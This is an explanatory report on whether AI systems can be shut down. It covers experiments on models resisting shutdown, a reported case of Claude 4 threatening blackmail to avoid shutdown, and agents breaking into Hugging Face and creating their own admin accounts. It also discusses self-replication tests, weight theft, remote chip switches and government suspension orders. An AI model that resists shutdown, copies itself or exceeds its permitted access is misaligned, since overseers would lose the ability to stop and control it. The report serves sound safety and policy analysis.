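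Suppose an agent earns 10 points if shutdown comes early and 30 if it comes late, and each is equally likely. It could give up 2 points to interfere with the shutdown mechanism, which would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 95 percent. An ordinary agent expects 20 points if it doesn't interfere and 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 28 = 27 if it does, so it interferes. A POST agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Not interfering earns it 10 points instead of 8 if shutdown comes early, and 30 instead of 28 if it comes late, so it leaves the mechanism alone.

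Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between 10 points with an early shutdown and 30 with a late one, raising the 30 to 31 would make it prefer the late shutdown, and it would then give up something to get it. A POST agent would still have no preference after the increase.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used simple agents to test a training method meant to make AI systems accept shutdown. The agent receives less reward each time it repeats a run length it has already chosen, so it learns to vary how long it runs while doing as well as possible within each run.

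Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models from the Qwen and Llama families, then tested them in unfamiliar situations where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut the average probability that a model would do so from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half for both models to 1 percent for Qwen and almost none for Llama.

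These results are encouraging for an early method but far short of what an emergency would require, because a model can leave the shutdown time alone in most runs and still interfere in nearly a third.

The method can also reduce performance. Thorstad discusses a grid game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. A standard agent presses the button whenever that brings more coins. A fully neutral agent picks each length half the time. If the short game yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins while the standard agent would collect 100, and the gap would grow with the number of coins in the long game. The loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so it might be small for a system whose operator sets the running time.

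### Palisade's experiment and the reply from Google DeepMind

The best-known shutdown experiments on language models come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025 its researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

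According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when their instructions did not tell them to allow it. Adding an instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction told the models to comply even if doing so interfered with their current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

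A 2 percent chance that a model resists shutdown would still matter in an emergency. If an operator told 1,000 running copies of the model to stop, about 20 would carry on.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied the same year that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did, as BlueDot's *shutdown resistance revisited* recounts. The models had conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear indication of which took priority.

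The DeepMind team reproduced the resistance and then varied the instructions it gave its own Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance warning of a shutdown, Gemini complied immediately in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When the team warned it that a shutdown notice might come and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84 percent. When the team also specified that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, the figure reached 100 percent. The team counted any hesitation as a failure, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

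With the same wording, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, complied in every run, with at least 500 runs each. All three models also complied when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. By the formula for failure-free trials given earlier, 1,000 runs without a failure put the true failure rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and 500 runs put it below about 0.6 percent.

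Those limits apply only to that situation and that wording. The team also tried Palisade's own clarified instructions and found they worked less well. An official who orders a shutdown in an emergency can't count on the operator having used the right words weeks earlier, so developers would need to train models to give shutdown priority or include the instruction in every deployment.

The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no advance warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The share was 89 percent in runs where it had been warned and still failed to comply. A model that treats the notice as a puzzle might resist in a test but stop in real use, or it might make the same mistake about a shutdown notice in a real emergency.

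Thorstad gives several reasons for not drawing strong conclusions from Palisade's results. The study used one kind of task, and nobody would have been harmed if the model had kept working. Once the instructions were clearer, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. The three models that resisted most date from 2025, so the results are also weak evidence about newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

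The model's behaviour in an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025 is harder to attribute to conflicting instructions. Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, which goes well beyond carrying on with a set of maths problems. But the scenario was artificial, and Thorstad notes that all sides regard the existing experiments on shutdown as highly limited.

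### Survival or finishing the task

A model that resists shutdown might value its own survival, or it might only be trying to finish its assigned task. Both motives can produce the same behaviour in Palisade's test, so researchers need tests in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour. The last two tests in the table are suggestions that the studies described above did not include.

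| Test | If the model values survival | If it only wants to finish the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | It resists | It complies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time |
| Clear instructions put shutdown first | It may still resist | It complies | The same three models complied every time; Grok 4 resisted in 2% of Palisade's runs |
| The model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | It resists more | It behaves as before | The same three models complied every time |
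| Another copy will finish the task | It resists | It complies | Not tested |
| The task itself requires the model to shut down | It delays or refuses | It complies | Not tested |

The results favour the task explanation for Palisade's maths test, and Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to complete the task accounts for much of the behaviour. The results don't rule out a weak preference for survival, because the DeepMind team had already given models very clear instructions to comply when it told them they would be wiped, and those instructions could have outweighed such a preference. A more sensitive test would keep the original, ambiguous instructions and compare a temporary pause with permanent deletion. If models resisted more when they expected deletion, a preference for survival would be the better explanation.

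Researchers could also train a model to pursue some goal, such as keeping a simulated factory running, and then tell it to shut down without giving it any task in the prompt. If it resisted, a conflict between written instructions could not be the reason. If models trained on different goals all resisted even when shutting down would not interfere with their goals, survival would be a more likely motive.

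The best remedy depends on why a model resists shutdown. If the resistance comes from the task in the prompt, a developer can reduce it by adding an instruction that shutdown comes first, as long as the model follows instructions. If the model has acquired a lasting preference for survival, it may only learn from that instruction what its operators want to hear, and the developer would have to change its training.

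The motive for resisting shutdown matters less for public safety. An agent that works out, for every new task, that it must keep running to finish could be as hard to stop as one that valued survival for its own sake. The AI Kill Switch Act would count interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident, whatever the motive.

Agents that resist shutdown in order to finish a task could also resist more as developers train them for longer work. The persistence that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra is a warning sign, although those findings didn't concern shutdown. Developers could measure this resistance by telling agents to stop at random points in long, realistic jobs and comparing how often they comply near the start and near the end. If agents complied less often near the end, operators would need a way to stop them without their cooperation.

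## Can a running AI system be found and stopped?

Whoever controls the computer running an AI system can switch it off without the system's cooperation. The difficulty is finding every computer running the system and getting its owner to act.

### From one account to a whole network

Operators and governments can intervene at several levels. Narrow steps affect few people, but they work only against a user or agent that someone has identified. Broader steps can stop a system that nobody has identified, but they also stop a lot of harmless work. The times in the table are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

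| Step | Who can take it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The company that provides access | Minutes | The customer's harmless work |
| Stop inference | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes to hours | Every product that depends on the model |
| Revoke an agent's credentials (its passwords and access keys) | The owner of each system the agent can enter | Minutes per system, but days without a full list | Other software that uses the same credentials |
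| Remove the weights from servers | The developer and every partner with a copy | Hours to days | Any quick return to service |
| Cut power to a data centre | The data centre's operator, or a power company with the operator's help | Minutes to days | The work of every other customer in the building |
| Disable chips | The chips' owner; a manufacturer or government only if the chips have a remote switch | Minutes | Everything else that runs on those chips |
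| Restrict networks | The operator for one site; network companies for a region | Minutes for a site, days for a country | Everything that needs the connection |

Suspending an account leaves the model running, so an attacker can open another account. Stopping inference halts every agent that uses the model, but software that an agent has already installed on someone else's machine keeps running. The machine's owner has to find and remove it.

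Agents can also create their own credentials. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had set up. A list of the accounts that people had issued would not have included any of them.

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. A government that cut the grid supply would still need the operator to switch those off, or would have to wait for the fuel to run out.

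Disconnecting a site from the internet can be a good first step when nobody knows what has gone wrong. The model keeps running, but it can't reach outside systems while investigators look for the cause. OpenAI did this in July, when it initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from its research workloads.

### A model on its developer's own servers

The Hugging Face breach should have been an easy case. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could stop them without anyone else's permission. The table is based on OpenAI's account of the incident.

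| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advise that it doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline; cyber evaluations resume two days later |
| 8 July | Agents in cyber evaluations gain access to the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
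| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the unreleased model family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the unreleased model, and to models derived from it |
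| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that containment took two days from detection and that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help. But a victim can protect only its own systems. OpenAI was still running the models a week later, and they could have attacked someone else.

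Finding the source took longer than ending the attack. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert of 19 July, and the company took another day to link them to the Hugging Face breach. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July.

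Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. The companies saw the connection only when they compared their evidence on 20 July. A shared office where victims and developers could compare such evidence immediately might have saved several days.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal system in unintended ways, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages to one another meant.

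Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the evaluations quickly but took nine more days to find the last version. If a government had ordered it to shut down the whole model family, the company could have wrongly confirmed on 23 July, in good faith, that it had complied. A legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help with this last stage only if it required an up-to-date list of every running copy.

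AISI had a similar incident the same month, when agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff discovered the incident on 28 July and contained it within roughly an hour. But the tests had begun on 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

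### Copies held by cloud partners

Developers also let cloud companies run their models and sell access to them. A developer can ask a cloud company to stop running a model, and a contract can require the company to do so within an hour. But the developer may not be able to see every machine that holds a copy, including backups and servers in other countries.

A small chance of failure at each site adds up when there are many sites. If Alder, the imaginary model from earlier, ran at 20 sites and each had a 99 percent chance of shutting down all its copies, the chance that all 20 succeeded would be 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. That leaves about an 18 percent chance that at least one copy would still be running.

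Encryption can reduce this risk. The developer gives partners only encrypted weights, and a server has to obtain a key from the developer each time it loads the model. If the developer withdraws the key, no server can load the model again, which makes a forgotten backup much less dangerous. The partner still has to act, because servers that have already loaded the model keep running until someone stops them. OpenAI took related steps after the breach, moving the affected versions to restricted storage, removing the available copies from their original locations and beginning to change the keys.

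An order is harder to enforce when a partner's data centre is abroad and the local government objects. The developer can still withdraw the key, but a partner with a decrypted copy might keep running it. A developer that wants to be able to stop its model everywhere would therefore have to choose partners and countries partly by whether they would comply.

### Stolen weights

A thief has no contract with the developer and does not need the developer's keys once the weights are decrypted, so the best chance to stop a theft is while the weights are being copied out. If Alder's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over a connection of 1 gigabit a second in about four and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which is longer than the 11 days OpenAI's agents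 were online before the alert. The cap would barely affect normal use because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, although a thief might compress the weights or carry them out on a disk.

If a model's weights are stolen, a government's options depend on who has the copy. Police can seize servers from a criminal group, and a cloud company can close the account of a customer it identifies. Neither is likely to help if a foreign intelligence service has the weights. A government could use records of chip locations to find large data centres, but not to identify the model running inside.

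An AI agent that copied its own weights would have to find somewhere to run them. If it rented machines, whoever it paid could cut it off. If it took over other people's machines, their owners might notice the slowdown or the electricity bill. Responders can use these weaknesses only after somebody realises that the copy exists.

### Open weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a website can still delete the files to prevent new downloads, and large cloud companies can refuse to host the model. These steps would make a dangerous model less convenient to use and might stop most businesses from using it, but they would not remove private copies.

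The developer can't patch weaknesses in an open-weight model either, AISI notes, because it no longer hosts the weights. AISI adds that people can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. A warning might persuade careful users to install a safer version, but attackers would keep the old one.

Some capable models are small enough to hide. A model with 27 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so investigators would have a better chance of finding someone running many copies of them.

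Even if a government can stop a closed model, open-weight models may soon offer similar abilities. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a government shut down Alder because of its cyber abilities, it might have only half a year to repair vulnerable systems before anyone could download a comparable model.

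The same models also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face in July. If criminals ignored a ban that law-abiding companies obeyed, defenders would be worse off.

### Tests of self-replication

A model that could copy itself to new machines without help would be much harder to shut down, because responders would have to find every copy. AISI studies this ability with RepliBench, which tests the separate skills a model would need, such as passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing power and obtaining its own weights.

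On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set themselves up on new machines and keep access to them.

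A model can be good at each step and still usually fail to complete the sequence. If it had an independent 60 percent chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. AISI therefore treats failure on the tests as evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) was the first paper to report the whole sequence, from hacking to self-replication, on deliberately weak test machines. An open-weight model made a chain of three copies of itself in 2 hours 41 minutes. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no access to its own weights, so it copied an open model's instead, and it set up a working copy in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. None of the targets had defenders,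 so these rates don't show how often a model would succeed against a well-run company.

Research that Anthropic published in October supports the same conclusion. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of self-replication, and that stronger ones such as GLM-5.2 completed all of them in simplified tests, particularly on poorly secured household devices. If copies could run on such devices, cutting power to data centres wouldn't stop them. But a smart television can't run a frontier model, so the hardest copies to find would probably also be the least capable.

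A model that can replicate itself won't necessarily do so. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The two findings are compatible because the experimenters had set up that situation to see what the models would do. A person could also tell a model to spread.

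The delays of July 2026 would matter far more with a system that could spread. In a hypothetical case where a single copy became two after a day and the number kept doubling daily, there would be 512 copies after the nine days from 11 to 20 July, when their source was finally known. Removing 99 percent of them would leave about five, which could grow to 640 in another week. A shortage of suitable machines would slow this growth, but removing most of the copies would only delay the spread.

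### Disabling chips from a distance

A remote switch in AI chips could in theory stop a stolen or self-copied model even if the machine's owner refused to help. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, an American lawmaker proposed in 2025 that AI chips verify their location and face restrictions on starting up, to prevent smuggling to China. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, opposed the idea, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., explained why in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

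Reber's main argument is that a hidden way to turn off chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so anyone who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

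Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that they did, but foreign customers would have good reason to buy elsewhere if American law required a backdoor.

The security argument is strong against a secret switch in every chip, but weaker against a publicly documented one only in data-centre chips, since game consoles and scanners wouldn't need it. Nvidia rejects any built-in control that the user can't override, but supports software tools that work with the user's knowledge and consent. An owner who consents can already turn the machine off, so a remote switch is useful mainly against owners who refuse, who have the most reason to disable it.

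One alternative would be a licence that expires. A chip would stop after 30 days unless it received a renewal code, so officials could stop it by not issuing one. If renewal dates were spread evenly, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after renewals stopped, which is too slow for an emergency but might be fast enough to limit a stolen model. A failure of the renewal service would also gradually shut down honest customers' chips. Chips already in use would have no such limit, so an uncooperative owner could use older hardware for at least several years.

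### RAND's study of last resorts

If a dangerous AI system had spread around the world, a government might consider far more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might conceivably attempt alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and many data centres might offer similar protection. The pulse could ruin power grids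 that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive but would probably not work. The internet has few central points of failure, and most of its largest network companies are outside the United States. Turning off the central servers that translate web addresses into numeric ones, most of which are run by American organisations, might not stop an AI system, because other computers keep copies of the records and the system could use the numeric addresses directly. There are also more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only keep the AI from spreading, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without the internet to coordinate the work.

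Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue system. Some would spread and use up the computing power it needed, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat a capable AI system might itself escape control, while a strictly limited one might lose. However, its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find machines wherever it could.

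Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. Where officials know which machines to target, local steps such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably work better and do less harm. The study does not cover local measures or attempts to deter or persuade the AI, so it does not show that every response to a rogue system would fail.

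RAND has also run exercises on how officials might respond. In one, *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior national security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how countries responded to one another. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state might retaliate against it while the agents continued to spread.

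### Hospitals, banks and power grids

OpenAI could shut down its research model in July without inconveniencing customers, because it had never released the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, but OpenAI reports no effect on product availability. OpenAI argues that customers use its models under safeguards that the tests had switched off. In later tests, the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

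Stopping a model that essential services rely on would be much harder. A hospital that relies on Alder might have to delay urgent treatment. A bank that uses it to detect fraud would have to block legitimate payments or let suspicious ones through. A power company that uses it to balance supply and demand would have only moments to replace it. A mistake could cause a blackout that also shuts down the hospital and the bank.

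These costs affect how much evidence an official needs before acting. If Alder's agents might cause $20 billion of damage and a full stop would prevent it, a stop that costs $2 billion is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. If preparation cuts the cost of stopping to $200 million, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Clear evidence may take a week or more to arrive, so an official can act sooner if services can cope without the model.

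The right fallback depends on the service. A hospital could switch to an older model from another developer, with staff ready to schedule operations by hand if that failed too. A bank could return to fixed rules and temporarily lower the limit on payments. A grid operator needs conventional control software that is already running and can take over at once. A fallback from the same developer is convenient, but it might have the same fault as the model it replaces or be covered by the same order.

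Everyone may also need the backup at the same time. If essential services send Alder a million requests a minute and other developers have spare capacity for only 200,000, four in five requests will fail, even if every hospital has signed a contract for a backup. Governments could ask developers to reserve capacity for essential services, or decide in advance which services get priority.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues for making resilience and risk management core parts of national AI strategy. Drills are a practical way to test a service's resilience. A hospital could turn off Alder in one department on a quiet morning, time the switch to the backup, and then repeat the drill across the whole building. It might discover that its laboratory software also depends on Alder through a supplier, or that new staff have never scheduled an operation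 themselves.

Developers and their cloud partners could run drills too. They could choose a little-used model, order every site without warning to stop it, and measure how long it takes to find the last copy. Such a drill before July 2026 might have taught OpenAI to look for the version it found only on 29 July.

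## Will governments and companies carry out a shutdown?

A shutdown needs an official willing to order it and a company willing to obey. In the summer of 2026 the American government twice restricted access to a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

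After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

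The two sides disagree about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic considered the weakness minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same attack demonstration.

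Anthropic wanted to restore access to its product, so its tests are not neutral evidence, but the government has not published any tests of its own. One of the eight models was China's Kimi K2.7, so cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from them. A better argument for the order is that a narrow weakness might lead someone to a broader one and expose the full abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic says that nobody had found a broader one, and that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

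On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models before release. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to reimpose the controls, but the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal.

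The government could therefore stop a commercial model within hours, but it took 18 days to reverse the decision. Anthropic obeyed an order that it publicly called a misunderstanding. This is encouraging evidence that companies would comply, though Anthropic also had good reason to expect a short interruption.

### The legal basis and the missing appeal

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to control chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

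The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power under a 2018 law to set interim controls on emerging technology. The other was a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence services. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

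It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so the developer has not released the technology to that user. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible, because some outputs, such as attack code, might count as controlled technology. But he thinks the order lacked a standard for when officials should use that authority.

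A company would have trouble appealing such an order. *Administrative Procedure*, a section of the export control law in the U.S. Code, exempts most decisions under that law from the general statute on court review of federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that courts can't review a decision under the general statute where another law rules out review. A challenger would probably have to argue that the department had acted outside its powers altogether.

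Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, and the department could try the same method again.

### The request to OpenAI

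Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview instead of making it widely available as planned. Altman began his announcement with "Bad news" and said the government had requested the change, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI also told the government which partners had access. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later.

OpenAI had even less to appeal against than Anthropic. Under the general statute, courts review only an agency's final actions, and a request that a company agrees to is unlikely to qualify as one. Nobody had to set out the evidence or sign an order. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it would have risked export controls like those imposed on Anthropic.

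According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary process. One forceful order can thus lead companies to comply with later requests without a legal fight. Officials can get a model held back quickly this way, but outsiders can't tell whether the officials had a good reason.

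The two cases also raise doubts about whether the government treats companies equally. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February. A federal judge has ruled that the department's actions were unlawful retaliation. The ruling doesn't prove the Commerce Department had the same motive in June, but it is a good reason to require officials to publish their evidence.

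### Pauses that companies chose themselves

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI says it stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted the jobs one by one as it made them secure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the run went ahead on 28 August.

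The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several routes to the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed training with internet access blocked, and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to 2 September, which would mean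 that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but that date may be a mistake.

Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

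These pauses delayed the companies' work and cost them money, and OpenAI's pause led it to find flaws. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when training resumed.

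The pauses also mostly affected research. OpenAI kept working on its customer products, according to Fortune (2026). It gave up future sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody depended on that model yet. None of this shows that a company would voluntarily withdraw its main product while customers were paying for it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The previous version included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

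A serious argument for this change is that the public may be no safer if the most careful developer stops and a reckless one takes its place. But the new condition releases a company from its promise in a close race, when it is most tempted to cut corners. A model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for a median of only about seven weeks, so a developer could rarely claim enough of a lead for a long pause.

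OpenAI still says it will slow or stop if it can't make a system safe enough, and cites its summer pause as proof. Amodei has made a similar promise for Anthropic. Each company can decide for itself whether a system can be made safe enough, and can rewrite the promise if keeping it becomes too expensive.

### Fines and the cost of stopping

A law could make it more expensive to keep a dangerous model running than to stop it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency shutdown order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If that figure is right, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day, roughly ten times the maximum fine.

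| Company's annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the bill's minimum) | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $2 billion (Alder's developer) | $5.5 million | 365% |
| $70 billion (reported for OpenAI) | $192 million | 10% |

The fine would ruin the smallest company covered, but the largest could afford it. Even if the largest company's true annual revenue were $40 billion, the fine would be only 18 percent of its daily revenue.

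A shutdown order might not affect all of a company's revenue, however. If the model brought in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, stopping it for 30 days would cost about $575 million in sales, while defying the order would cost up to $600 million in fines. Complying would also save the expense of running the model. If the model brought in half the revenue, the lost sales would be almost $2.9 billion, far more than the maximum fine. Congress could fix this by tying the maximum fine to revenue, for example by setting it at twice what the company earns from the model each day.

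The threat of prison is also a deterrent. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences for wilful defiance, and export control orders like the one in June also carry criminal penalties. Executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas shareholders can absorb a fine. That personal risk may explain Anthropic's quick compliance better than the threat of any fine.

Pausing also wastes money a company has already committed. A company with contracts for $10 billion of training compute a year would lose about $300 million in an 11-day halt, unless it could use the chips to serve customers instead. According to Fortune, OpenAI's new security controls add an average of 20 percent to the computing cost of some parts of training. If they added 20 percent to the whole $10 billion, they would cost $2 billion a year. A company might therefore prefer an occasional short pause to permanent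 safeguards that would make pauses less necessary.

Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day suspension was longer than the brief outages for which customer contracts usually provide credits, but might have been too short to let a customer cancel. A contract could excuse the developer for obeying a shutdown order and require it to help customers move to another model. The developer would then have less reason to fight the order, and a mistaken order would harm its customers less.

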